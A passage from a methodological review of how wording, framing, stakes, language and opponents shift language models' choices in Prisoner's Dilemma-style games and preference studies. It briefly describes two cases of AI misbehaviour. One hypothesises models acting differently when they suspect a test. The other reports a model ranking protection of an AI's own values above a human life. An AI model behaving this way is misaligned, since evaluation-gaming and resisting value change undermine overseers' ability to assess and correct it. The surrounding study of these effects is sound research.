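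With ten random formats per task, the median spread in accuracy was 7.5 points, and the largest spread for Llama-2-13B was 76. When either the 13-billion or the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 led the other by at least two points in one format, it trailed by at least two points in a second format about 14 per cent of the time. A format that suited one model often did not suit another, so giving every model the same prompt does not guarantee a fair comparison. The same search over formats works for games if the tester measures the cooperation rate instead of accuracy.

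### The layout of the history

In a repeated game, the record of earlier rounds can become the longest part of the prompt. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) tested eight ways of writing this record in a game where identical agents choose routes through a congested road network. The eight versions combined three choices: the full conversation or a summary, payoffs or regrets (how much more the best route would have earned), and everyone's past moves or only the agent's own. Play came closer to equilibrium with summaries, regrets and less information about other agents' moves.

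Only the first choice, between the full conversation and a summary, is close to a format change. Regrets give the agent information that its own payoffs do not, and leaving out other players' moves removes information. The summary also changes the content somewhat, because it drops the model's earlier replies and the reasoning in them. A strict test would present the same moves and payoffs in sentences in one prompt and in a table in the other.

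### When a paraphrase is equivalent

Paraphrases are harder to check than changes in punctuation. In *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) built GAMA-Bench, a set of eight games for groups of ten copies of a model. To test how much wording affected GPT-3.5's choices, they had GPT-4 rewrite each prompt four times and checked the rewrites by hand. In one game, the Diner's Dilemma, players split a restaurant bill. Each player gains by ordering the costly dish, though all would be better off if everyone ordered the cheap one. GPT-3.5 ordered the costly dish in 4 per cent of decisions under the original prompt and 57 per cent under one rewrite. The rate never exceeded 6.5 per cent in five runs of the original prompt, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

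The researchers suspected that rewriting had introduced misinformation. In another of their games, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. One rewrite tells the players to compute the median of the numbers but later calls it the average. If five players pick 10, 10, 10, 10 and 100, two-thirds of the average is about 19, but two-thirds of the median is about 7. The hand check missed this error, and nobody could have found it from the scores. GPT-3.5 scored 70 under the faulty rewrite and 65 under the original, on a scale where 100 means that everyone picks 0, the equilibrium. Its lowest score, 48, came from a rewrite with correct rules, though the message announcing each round's results calls the target number a "target percentage".

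A better check is to have someone who has not seen the original game read the variant and write down the payoffs, the number of rounds and what each player knows. A program then compares these answers with the original game. The tester can also ask the model, under each wording, what it would earn for every pair of actions. If the model answers correctly under both wordings but chooses differently, a misread payoff is unlikely to be the reason.

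Neither check detects differences in connotation. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* includes one variant that replaces role names such as "Industrialist" and "Activist" with synonyms, and another that describes the roles in more explicit detail. The payoffs stay the same in both, but a "campaigner" may not suggest quite the same person as an "activist", and it is hard to add detail without adding information. Two wordings can be more or less similar in meaning, so no test will settle every case. Sclar and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the descriptors unchanged, but their results therefore don't show the effect of rewording. A tester can instead group the variants by how strictly they preserve meaning and report each group separately. If a model's choices change when only the spacing does, the model is sensitive to format whether or not the synonyms are equivalent.

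### What each summary hides

Once the variants have passed these checks, the tester runs each one several times and computes a cooperation rate for each. Three invented models, each tested with ten wordings, show why no single summary is enough:

| | Cooperation rate by wording | Mean | Standard deviation | Range | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 80% under nine, 0% under one | 72% | 24 points | 80 points | 0% |
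| **Model B** | 96% under five, 48% under five | 72% | 24 points | 48 points | 48% |
| **Model C** | 80% under five, 0% under five | 40% | 40 points | 80 points | 0% |

The standard deviation measures how far the rates typically lie from their mean. It does not distinguish model A, which fails under one unusual wording, from model B, which shifts under half of them. The range and the lowest rate do, but they cannot distinguish A from C. None of these figures identifies the wordings responsible, so the tester should also publish the rate for each wording. Which rate is the worst case depends on the use. The lowest rate matters to someone who needs a reliable partner, while someone worried about exploitation may care more about the highest.

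The range is also sensitive to noise. Suppose a model cooperates with probability 0.5 under every wording, and the tester makes 20 one-round runs of each. With ten wordings, the highest and lowest rates will differ by about 34 percentage points on average by chance. With 40 wordings, the average gap will be about 48 points, although the model is no less stable.

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues propose a worst-case score based on the two prompts that differ most:

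$$R = 1 - \frac{1}{\log 2}\max_{x,x'} D_{\mathrm{JS}}(\pi_x,\pi_{x'}).$$

Here $\pi_x$ is the model's distribution over actions under prompt *x*, and $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and log 2 for distributions with no action in common. A score of 1 means that wording makes no difference. Moderate shifts lower the score only slightly, so they can be easy to miss from the score alone. For example, a model that cooperates 60 per cent of the time under one prompt and 40 per cent under another still scores 0.97.

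### Eight models in the dictator game

In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) applied much of this procedure to the dictator game. They tested DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3 Haiku, Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. About half of these models date from before 2025. They wrote ten neutral instructions by hand, because they doubted that a model's rewrites would stay neutral, and ran each ten times at temperature 1, which gave up to 100 answers per model and setting.

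The standard setting was 10 dollars and the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." The researchers then varied one element at a time, with eight versions of each:

| Element | Versions | Is it still the same task? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | empty, three very short ones, and long ones attributed to DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini | nearly, for the short ones; the long ones add instructions |
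| Amount | small and large numbers, some with 10 or 20 decimal places | no, the stakes change |
| Unit | various currencies and spellings of them, litres of water, kilograms of rice | only if the unit stays the same and its spelling changes |

Most models usually split the sum equally, which is more than people typically give. DeepSeek and Claude almost always split it equally, while Gemini, Grok and, to some extent, Mixtral were erratic. Models that departed from an equal split mostly gave away more than half, except Qwen, which more often kept the larger share. The long DeepSeek and Grok system prompts made several models more generous, and the Claude prompt had little effect. The paper is not fully consistent about DeepSeek, which it describes both as markedly more generous under its own system prompt and as barely changing in any setting.

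The researchers note that a new amount or unit changes the task slightly. Somebody might well share ten litres of water differently from ten dollars. Gemini gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", which is the clearest format effect because both names refer to the same currency.

Two features of the design limit what the results can show about wording. The plots pool the ten instructions with the ten repeats, so they don't show whether a model is sensitive to wording or picks at random between the same splits every time. Each model also replied in free text and then converted its own reply into an amount kept, an amount given or a refusal. Conversion errors would make a model look erratic even if its decisions were steady. The "BTC" result is worth checking by hand because the unit's name can also appear in the reply, where it could cause such errors.

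### Averages without a population

A statistician might object to averaging over prompts because a sample mean normally estimates something about a population, such as all adults in a country. Nobody has a list of all the ways to word a Prisoner's Dilemma, and ten wordings from one research team are not a random sample. A different mix of wordings could give a different average, just as a different mix of opponents can, and neither average would be more correct.

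Testers can partly address this by defining the family of prompts. Foster's 12 versions cover every combination of the chosen letters, assignments and orders, so their average describes that whole family and no sampling is needed. A grammar defines a larger family, from which a program can draw prompts at random. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a fixed list for each game, with a base prompt and 40 rewrites, nearly all by ChatGPT. This list is clearly defined, but it reflects how ChatGPT tends to write, and the rewrites change the story as well as the format. A company could sample the prompts its own users send, so that the average describes a population it cares about.

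Some claims do not require a defined population of prompts. If two equivalent prompts produce clearly different cooperation rates, the model's behaviour depends on format, however the tester found the prompts. Sclar and colleagues treat the spread over ten formats as a lower bound, because further formats can only widen it. But a small range over ten prompts cannot establish stability under rewording in general, since an eleventh might produce a different rate. A tester therefore cannot claim that a model "cooperates 70 per cent of the time across prompts" without defining the prompts, but can report that figure for a family of prompts that other people can reconstruct.

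## Changing the story, the stakes, the language or the task

A new story, unlike a format change, may give a player relevant new information. If a prompt says that the other player is an old friend, a sensible person would revise their guess about what the friend will do and might care more about what the friend earns, even if the payoffs stay the same. A shift in the cooperation rate is therefore not necessarily a fault. For each change of description, the tester has to decide whether it carries information that a sensible player would use.

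### One game with two names

In separate experiments by Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004), American college students and Israeli trainee pilots played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma called either the Wall Street Game or the Community Game. Players cooperated more when it was called the Community Game, both in the first round and overall. People who tried to predict the players' behaviour, including the pilots' instructors, badly underestimated the effect of the name. Predictions based on players' reputations did not separate those who cooperated from those who defected.

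The name may have made players more generous, or it may have changed what they expected from each other. Other experimenters later compared a Community Game with a Stock Market Game. The difference in cooperation disappeared when only one of the two players controlled their own action, and when the players moved one after the other. If the word "Community" had just made people want to cooperate, it should have had the same effect in those versions, so expectations are the better explanation.

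*Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) supports this explanation, even though its effect ran in the opposite direction. People contributed more when the game was called Wall Street, but the difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for what players believed about each other. The evidence in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* is less clear, because framing had mixed effects and both preferences and beliefs predicted how much people contributed. Players can therefore treat a game's name as information about the other player, but its effect depends on what they take it to mean.

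The same reasoning suggests a check for language models. Against a fixed-strategy opponent, a model can soon learn more about the opponent from the history of play than from the game's name. If the name affects play by changing what the model expects of its opponent, the effect should therefore shrink over the rounds, while a direct effect of the words could last until the end.

### Friends and chief executives

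Lorè and Heydari (2024), in *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, tested how framing affects the behaviour of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They used four games and five settings, with 300 runs per condition. The settings were an international summit, an environmental negotiation, a team talk, a meeting between chief executives, and a conversation between friends aiming for a compromise.

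Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues later estimated the cooperation rates for the executives and the friends from the published charts. Each pair in the table lists the executives' rate first and the friends' rate second.

| Game | What earns a player more | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | always defecting | 9%, 32% | 0%, 99% | 3%, 91% |
| Snowdrift (or Chicken) | doing the opposite of the other player | 13%, 34% | 0%, 99% | 14%, 93% |
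| Stag Hunt | doing the same as the other player | 17%, 34% | 82%, 100% | 57%, 100% |
| Prisoner's Delight | always cooperating | 19%, 43% | 100%, 100% | 86%, 100% |

Expecting a friend to be more likely to cooperate could explain the change in the Stag Hunt. In this game, two cooperators earn 10 points each, a lone cooperator earns 2, a lone defector earns 5, and two defectors earn 3 each. If the other player cooperates with probability *q*, cooperating earns 10*q* + 2(1 − *q*) on average and defecting earns 5*q* + 3(1 − *q*), so cooperating is better whenever *q* is above 1/6. A player that expects more cooperation from friends than from business rivals should cooperate more often with friends, even if it cares only about its own points.

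In Snowdrift the same trust should push a selfish player towards defection. Two cooperators earn 5 each, a lone cooperator earns 3, a lone defector earns 10, and two defectors earn 2 each, so cooperating is better only when *q*, the probability that the other player cooperates, is below 1/6. But GPT-4 never cooperated with an executive and almost always cooperated with a friend. Self-interest alone could explain this only if GPT-4 expected friends to defect. More plausibly, it gave weight to the friend's points, followed a norm about how friends behave, or treated "aiming for a compromise" as an instruction.

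None of these would be a mistake by the model. A claim such as "GPT-4 defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma" is still wrong, because GPT-4 defected in all 300 runs with one story but in only 4 of 300 with the other.

### A score for the size of the shift

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues applied their robustness score to these rates. For two stories with cooperation rates *p* and *q*, the score works out as

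$$R = 1 - \left[H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2}\right],$$

where $H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ measures how unpredictable a yes-or-no choice is. It is 0 if the model always makes the same choice and 1 if the two choices are equally likely. The part in square brackets is the normalised Jensen-Shannon divergence. It measures how much easier the model's choice becomes to predict once somebody knows which story the model read.

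Two cases from the Prisoner's Dilemma, using the unadjusted counts, show how the score behaves:

| | Cooperations with executives | Cooperations with friends | *H* of the average rate | Average of the two *H* values | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 of 300 | 296 of 300 | 1.000 | 0.051 | 0.05 |
| GPT-3.5 | 26 of 300 | 97 of 300 | 0.732 | 0.667 | 0.93 |

GPT-4's score is close to the minimum, as it should be, because the story almost completely determines its choice. GPT-3.5 scores 0.93 even though its cooperation rate nearly quadrupled, rising by 24 percentage points.

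A model can score high and still play badly. In the Prisoner's Delight, cooperating earns more whatever the other player does. GPT-3.5 cooperated in only 19 per cent of runs with executives and 43 per cent with friends, yet it scores about 0.95.

Lorè and Heydari described GPT-3.5 as highly sensitive to context, but on the 2026 score it is the most robust of the three models. Both descriptions fit the same data. GPT-3.5's rate moved by 17 to 24 points when the story changed but by only about 10 points between the four games, so the story affected it more than the payoffs did. The 2026 score measures only the shift between stories, which was much larger for GPT-4 in two of the games.

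Averaging over games loses even more information. GPT-4 scores 0.05 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 0.04 in Snowdrift, 0.91 in the Stag Hunt and 1 in the Prisoner's Delight, so its average of 0.50 is far from its score in any of the four games.

The published scores are higher than these because Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cut every departure from perfect robustness by 30 per cent. This raises GPT-4's average from 0.50 to 0.65 and the average for all three models from about 0.69 to 0.78. They call the cut conservative but acknowledge that it does not estimate the error in reading the charts, so the figure of 30 per cent is arbitrary. The cut is conservative only in the sense that it guards against overstating the effect of stories. It can make a model look more robust than it is, which is the worse error for someone who needs a reliable model. The published confidence intervals also leave out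 the error in reading the charts, since they treat the counts as exact.

### Stories without a payoff table

Robinson and Burden (2025), in *Framing the Game*, left out the payoff table to make the situations closer to those in which models are used. They had Llama 3.3 70B write short stories based on a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The stories varied in topic, in whether the setting was real-world or imaginary, and in whether the two sides were allies, neutral or enemies. Each combination had 100 stories, and each story appeared twice, once with the labels A and B swapped.

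Both models cooperated most with allies and least with enemies. GPT-4o cooperated with allies in 72 per cent of cases, with neutral parties in 61 per cent and with enemies in 44 per cent. For Llama 3.3 the rates were 54, 49 and 40 per cent. GPT-4o averaged 59 per cent in both real and imaginary worlds, but this average hid opposite changes that cancelled out. In stories about allies in fifth-century politics, for example, its rate fell from 98 per cent in the real world to 37 per cent in an imaginary one.

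Stories like these may not all describe the same game. In one, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank each choose between strict and flexible loan terms. If both choose strict terms, they achieve "a moderate level of success". If only the World Bank chooses flexible terms, it gains "a short-term reputation boost". The story is a Prisoner's Dilemma only if the boost is worth more than the moderate success, which the text doesn't specify. A reader could reasonably value the boost less because it comes at an ally's expense. Changing the relationship between the players may therefore change the payoffs as well as the framing.

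Robinson and Burden also left out the payoff table to avoid answers that followed a memorised pattern, because a model that sees one can tell that it is playing a game, and perhaps that someone is testing it. The models often recognised the Prisoner's Dilemma anyway and named it in their reasoning. Their choices varied as much from story to story in those cases as in the others.

Suspecting a test is different from recognising a famous game. A model that cooperates more when it suspects a test will cooperate more often in the laboratory than in use. Comparing runs where the model's reasoning mentions a test with runs where it doesn't would give weak evidence of this, because the same feature of a prompt could cause both the suspicion and the choice. A model could also suspect a test without writing so. A better experiment would keep the game fixed and change only a cue, for example by telling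 the model that somebody will act on its answer.

### Multiplying the payoffs

A tester can leave the story alone and multiply every payoff by the same number. In game theory this changes nothing if the payoffs measure exactly how much each player values each outcome. But prompts usually give payoffs in units such as dollars or years in prison, and a sensible player may treat a week in prison differently from ten years. A model that reacts to the size of the stakes is therefore not necessarily making an error, but its behaviour should follow some intelligible pattern as the stakes grow.

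In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) multiplied the payoffs of a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma by 0.1, 1 and 10. They described the numbers as rewards and option A as defection. If the numbers were rewards, however, option A would be cooperation, so a reader who relied on that description would swap the cooperation and defection rates. The group's later work describes the numbers as penalties, which makes option A defection.

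The later work is *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026). An early version tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, and all three cooperated more at the two higher payoff multipliers than at 0.1. Higher stakes therefore seemed to produce more cooperation in general.

The final version covers newer models and ten multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000. Two copies of the same model played each other for ten rounds, and each model played 2,000 games. The penalties before multiplication were 2 each for mutual cooperation, 6 each for mutual defection, and 0 and 10 when only one player defected. With these models the rule no longer held:

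| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% (at 0.25) | 45% (at 1) | 8 points |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% (at 0.01) | 68% (at 5) | 24 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% (at 1,000) | 87% (at 0.25) | 19 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% (at 100) | 49% (at 0.1) | 10 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% (at 0.01) | 91% (at 2) | 64 points |

Noise alone would produce some range, so Huynh and colleagues shuffled the multipliers among the games 2,000 times and recalculated the range each time. About one shuffle in 400 gave a range as large as the real one for Claude, and none did for the other four models. They also repeated the Gemini games at four of the multipliers, and the rates differed from the first run by at most 4 points.

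The effect was already present in the first round, where Grok's rate varied by 76 points. Both players in each game were copies of one model and saw the same multiplier. In later rounds, a small initial difference could have grown as the copies reacted to each other, but in the first round they could respond only to the prompt.

Grok cooperated in 88 per cent of decisions at a multiplier of 10, 65 per cent at 100 and 87 per cent at 1,000. Concern about the stakes does not explain this pattern very well, because a player who cared about the size of the penalty would have little reason to cooperate less at 100 than at both 10 and 1,000. How the numbers are written may affect the model more than the amounts they stand for, though the experiment cannot establish this. A small check on Gemini is evidence against the simplest version of that idea. Writing the same penalties with three decimal places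 instead of two changed its cooperation rate by about 1 point, while raising the multiplier from 0.1 to 1 with three decimals throughout changed it by about 10.

Averaging over the five models would have hidden much of this. The average curve spans 15 points, while the individual models' curves span 25 on average, because some rates rose where others fell. In an analysis of all the conditions, the multiplier accounted for 6 per cent of the variation, and differences in how the models responded to it accounted for 18 per cent. Without Grok, the shared effect of the multiplier was too small to distinguish from chance, although the other models still differed in how they responded to it.

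One research group produced all of this evidence, with one family of prompts, so it may not apply to other wordings of the game. However, the checks are cheap, since the whole study cost less than 160 dollars, including pilot and failed runs.

### Prompt languages and a misleading persona

The same games were played in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic, and a faithful translation should not change what a sensible player does. An early version of the paper reported that native speakers had translated the prompts and checked that they were equivalent. But according to the final version, the Arabic and Chinese prompts describe the numbers as penalties and tell the model to maximise its reward, so a model that followed that instruction literally could aim for the largest penalty. This contradiction may therefore explain any difference between those two languages and the others.

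English, French and Vietnamese do not have this problem. The table gives cooperation rates at a multiplier of 1, with 40 games in each cell.

| Model | English | French | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44% | 37% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 86% | 55% | 50% |
| Grok 4.20 | 88% | 80% | 99% |

Vietnamese was the language in which Claude and GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated least and Grok cooperated most, so no single correction for language would work for every model. The gap between two models can depend on the language. GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok cooperated almost equally in English, but Grok cooperated 49 points more in Vietnamese. These differences cannot show that a model has absorbed a culture's attitude to cooperation, because each language has only one translation and another translator might have chosen different words.

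Language also changed the effect of the stakes. Grok's rate varied by 86 points across the ten multipliers in English but by 54 in French. The size of the payoff effect in one language is therefore a poor guide to its size in another.

Every prompt also contained a persona, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". Qwen3 cooperated in 7 per cent of decisions when told it was cooperative and 80 per cent when told it was selfish. Grok also cooperated more when told it was selfish, though the difference was smaller. Huynh and colleagues think the most likely cause is the story, in which two suspects face an interrogator. A "cooperative" suspect could be one who stays loyal to the other suspect or one who helps the police by confessing. The options were labelled A and B, which did not resolve the ambiguity.

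If that explanation is right, Qwen3 followed the persona and the testers misread the result. Asking each model whom a cooperative suspect would help, and which option that suspect would choose, would have revealed the problem. Gemini 3.5 and Claude cooperated more under the cooperative persona at most multipliers, by 22 and 21 points on average respectively, but less at the two smallest, by 46 and 22 points. The story was the same at every multiplier, so its ambiguity can't fully explain this reversal, and something about the very small numbers must also have contributed.

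### Making the same choice while writing something else

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) examined how much a task changes a model's choices outside games. The study collected more than 1.2 million choices between two options from Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each question appeared on its own and as part of four writing tasks: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script. A line before the question named the task, and a line after it told the model to reason within that task and then choose A or B.

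In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes", and two, democracy and life expectancy, were more factual. For each trait, the researchers used a statistical test to compare which country won each of the 105 possible pairings in two versions of the task, and then combined the evidence. They used the same test on Llama 3.3 70B to measure the effects of paraphrasing the question and changing the temperature.

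| What changed | Significant tests | Share | Number expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 | 10% | 1.5 |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 | 5% | 7.5 |
| Task | 22 of 60 | 37% | 3 |

The last column follows from the significance threshold of 0.05, at which about one test in twenty is significant even if nothing has changed. By that standard, the temperature had no detectable effect on which countries won, the evidence for an effect of paraphrasing is weak, and the task clearly mattered. The shares count how often an effect was detectable, so they do not show that the task's effect was seven times as large as the temperature's. Llama 3.3 was also the most task-sensitive of the four open models, narrowly ahead of Qwen3 and Mistral. Claude was more sensitive still, with 33 significant tests out of 60.

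Such shifts may be sensible for matters of taste. Someone writing a video script may pick the country that will entertain the audience, and that choice reflects the job more than the writer's opinion. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate a change in a model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user wants.

This defence is weaker for facts, because a country's life expectancy is the same in an essay as in a Reddit post. Yet 31 per cent of the tests on the two factual traits were significant, compared with 40 per cent for matters of taste. Claude's answers about life expectancy differed significantly in 6 of the 10 comparisons between tasks.

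### Coherent utilities and changing exchange rates

The second experiment addressed a 2025 claim by Mazeika and colleagues that coherent systems of values emerge in language models. According to Trhlik and colleagues, Mazeika's team had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes and fitted a utility function to each model's choices. The fit was better for larger models, and it held after translation into seven languages, rewording, new option labels and the addition of unrelated text.

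Trhlik and colleagues used the same kind of statistical model for 50 outcomes, including money gained or owed, lives saved in different regions, nuclear war and the model's own shutdown. Each outcome *A* has an average utility $\mu_A$ and a noise level $\sigma_A$, and the probability of choosing *A* over *B* is

$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

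where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap in utility into a probability. They fitted the model separately for each task and set the utility of "no change" to zero every time.

The overall order of the outcomes was very stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between pairs of tasks (1 means the orders are identical). That supports part of the earlier claim, but the test is lenient because the list includes outcomes as far apart as nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease. Neighbouring outcomes can swap places with hardly any effect on the correlation. About 61 per cent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks, and the order was least stable among outcomes about human lives.

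Exchange rates changed more. If saving a life has twice the utility of receiving a million dollars, the exchange rate between them is 2. For each pair of outcomes, the researchers divided the largest exchange rate across tasks by the smallest. The median of these ratios was 2.47, so a rate of 2 in one task could be about 5 in another. The 2.47 figure overstates the typical change, because it compares the two most extreme of five estimates and noise alone would push it above 1. Averaged over all pairs of tasks, the typical change was a factor of 1.55. Exchange rates are also unreliable when an outcome's utility is close to zero, which may explain some of the largest changes.

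The two studies are compatible. Mazeika and colleagues provide evidence that a model's answers to bare questions are consistent with one another and hold up under small edits to the prompt. Random or careless choices would not be this consistent, but, as Ajayi and colleagues argued, the consistency does not guarantee that the same scale of values extends to new situations. Trhlik and colleagues provide evidence that the scale changes with the task, mainly where outcomes are close in value. A model can therefore be coherent within every task but trade money against lives, for example, at different rates in different tasks.

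Claude Sonnet 4.6's rankings changed with the task. When the task was a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when the task was a video script, and for none when it was a news article, a Reddit post or the bare question.

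## Changing the opponent

A model's behaviour can depend on its opponent's moves and on the prompt's description of the opponent, for example as another AI or a copy of the same model. Testers sometimes change both at once. If they replace a tit-for-tat program with a second language model and say so in the prompt, a shift in the first model's cooperation rate could come from the new moves, the new description or both.

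### A player that reacts to the last move

*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) defines a reactive player as one whose chance of cooperating depends only on the other player's last move. Two probabilities are enough to describe such a player: *p*, its chance of cooperating after the other player cooperates, and *q*, its chance after the other player defects. These are the $p_C$ and $p_D$ used above. The difference *r* = *p* − *q* measures how strongly the player responds to the last move.

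If the opponent cooperates in a share *y* of rounds, the player's own long-run cooperation rate is

$$x = py + q(1-y) = q + ry.$$

Take a player with *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.1, so that *r* is 0.8:

| Opponent | Opponent's long-run rate | Player's long-run rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100% | 90% |
| Always defect | 0% | 10% |
| Random | 50% | 50% |
| Tit-for-tat | same as the player's | 50% |
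| A copy of the player | same as the player's | 50% |

In the last two rows *x* and *y* are equal, so *x* = 0.1 + 0.8*x*, which gives 0.5.

The player's policy is identical in all five rows, so its average rate means little without the list of opponents. The "reactive mean" from *Reactive means in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) avoids a hand-picked list by averaging over every possible reactive opponent, each equally likely. By symmetry, the player above scores 50 per cent. However, there is little reason to think the opponents a model meets in use are distributed this way.

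A player that ignores its opponent and flips a coin has *p* and *q* both equal to 0.5. It also cooperates half the time against a random opponent, tit-for-tat or its own copy. When either player meets its copy, the player and the copy both cooperate in a quarter of rounds, so the table of joint outcomes is the same for the two players. A tester could tell them apart by checking how each responds to its opponent's moves, or by adding an opponent that nearly always makes the same move.

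These are long-run rates, which rarely depend on the first move. According to *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023), the exceptions are two extreme cases, one of which is exact tit-for-tat. Two tit-for-tat players who both open with cooperation never stop cooperating. In short games, the first move matters for other players too. If the player with *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.1 plays ten rounds against a copy of itself, each will cooperate in 72 per cent of rounds on average if both open with cooperation, but in 28 per cent if both open with defection. Over 50 rounds, the figures are 55 and 45 per cent.

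### Estimating p and q from play

To estimate *p*, a tester takes all the rounds that come immediately after the opponent cooperates and computes the share in which the model cooperates. The tester estimates *q* the same way, using the rounds that come immediately after the opponent defects. Both estimates exclude the first round of each run.

Suppose a tester makes 30 runs of ten rounds, which gives 270 usable rounds. Against a random opponent, about 135 of them follow a defection by the opponent. If *q*, the model's probability of cooperating after such a defection, is 10 per cent, the standard error of its estimate is about 2.6 percentage points. Against an opponent that cooperates 95 per cent of the time, only about 14 rounds follow a defection, and the standard error is 8 points. Even if the model never cooperated in those 14 rounds, a true *q* as high as 19 per cent would be compatible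 with the data at the 95 per cent level.

This problem affected an experiment in *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), in which people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against GPT-5.2. Some participants could chat with the model before every round, some only before the first round, and some not at all. Anwar and Georgalos estimated which mix of standard strategies best explained the model's moves. Tit-for-tat made up 90 per cent of the mix without chat, 47 per cent with one chat and 64 per cent with a chat before every round. Grim trigger made up 43 per cent with one chat.

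The strategies "always cooperate", "tit-for-tat" and "grim trigger" all cooperate until somebody defects, so only the rounds after a defection help to distinguish them. These made up 46.5 per cent of all rounds without chat, but only about 16 per cent with chat, when people cooperated much more. Anwar and Georgalos therefore attribute the model's shifting strategy to the histories it faced. That is plausible, since the model opened with cooperation in roughly 90 per cent of games or more throughout. But the chat was also part of the model's prompt, and the model's messages often included a rule for how it would respond to defection, so some of the shift could be a real change in policy.

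A second difficulty is that *p* and *q* may be the wrong description. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last action after a good payoff and switches after a bad one, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma it cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round. Against a random opponent, it cooperates half the time whether the opponent last cooperated or defected. It therefore has the same *p* and *q* as the coin-flipper, although it never acts at random. Splitting the rounds by the model's own last move as well as the opponent's would reveal the rule.

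Describing a strategy in more detail requires more data. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) extends reactive players to those that respond to the opponent's last *n* moves, which requires a separate probability for each possible sequence of moves. That means two probabilities when *n* is 1, four when it is 2 and eight when it is 3. Some sequences will be rare against most opponents.

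A tester can write rare histories instead of waiting for them to occur in play. The tester puts a history into the prompt, such as one containing a defection after eight cooperations, and records only the model's next move. Repeating this 100 times gives 100 observations of that case. The drawback is that the written history attributes moves to the model that it did not choose and might never have chosen.

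### Fixed opponents, self-play and cross-play

| Opponent | What it can identify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed strategy | how the model responds to a known rule | how it responds to histories that the rule never produces |
| Self-play | how copies of the model behave together | whether a result comes from the model's own tendency or its copy's response |
| Cross-play | how a particular pair behaves | how much each of the two contributed |

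Fixed-strategy opponents let the tester control what the model experiences. Matching a reactive player against an always-cooperator and an always-defector measures its *p* and *q* directly. But these opponents may be unlike anything the model meets in use. For example, few customers or trading partners choose their actions at random.

Self-play is a relevant test when a company runs many copies of one model, but any change to the model or the shared prompt also changes the opponent, so a small change in behaviour can grow over the rounds. Suppose a reactive player cooperates with probability *p* after its opponent cooperates and *q* after its opponent defects. Its long-run cooperation rate in self-play is *q*/(1 − *r*), where *r* = *p* − *q*. If *p* is 0.9 and *q* rises from 0.1 to 0.2, this rate rises from 50 to 67 per cent, whereas against an opponent that cooperates at random half the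 time it rises only from 50 to 55 per cent.

In cross-play, the equation for *x* applies to both players, so a pair's two cooperation rates are not enough to determine the players' four probabilities. The tester can work these out from a record of every round if both players are reactive. If they are not, the tester needs to pair each model with several others. Even then, a ranking of the models holds only for that pool of partners, because removing one very aggressive model could raise some scores more than others.

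Live opponents also make it impossible to rerun a moment of the game with one thing changed. In *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether information about how an opponent operates would help an agent choose its strategy on an online platform for bargaining, negotiation and persuasion. They could not replay the same live opponent in the same state with and without that information, so they made the matched comparison in a simulation and also ran 334 live games of each type. The live gains were between 1.9 and 5.9 percentile points, and all three confidence intervals included zero. With a programmed opponent and a saved random seed, a tester can restart a game from any round.

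Opponents also differ in whether the model will play them again. In the human data used in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, people cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner but 28.5 per cent with shuffled partners. Several models kept cooperating under both arrangements. A model could therefore match the human rate in one arrangement without cooperating for the same reason people do.

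### A tournament against 240 strategies

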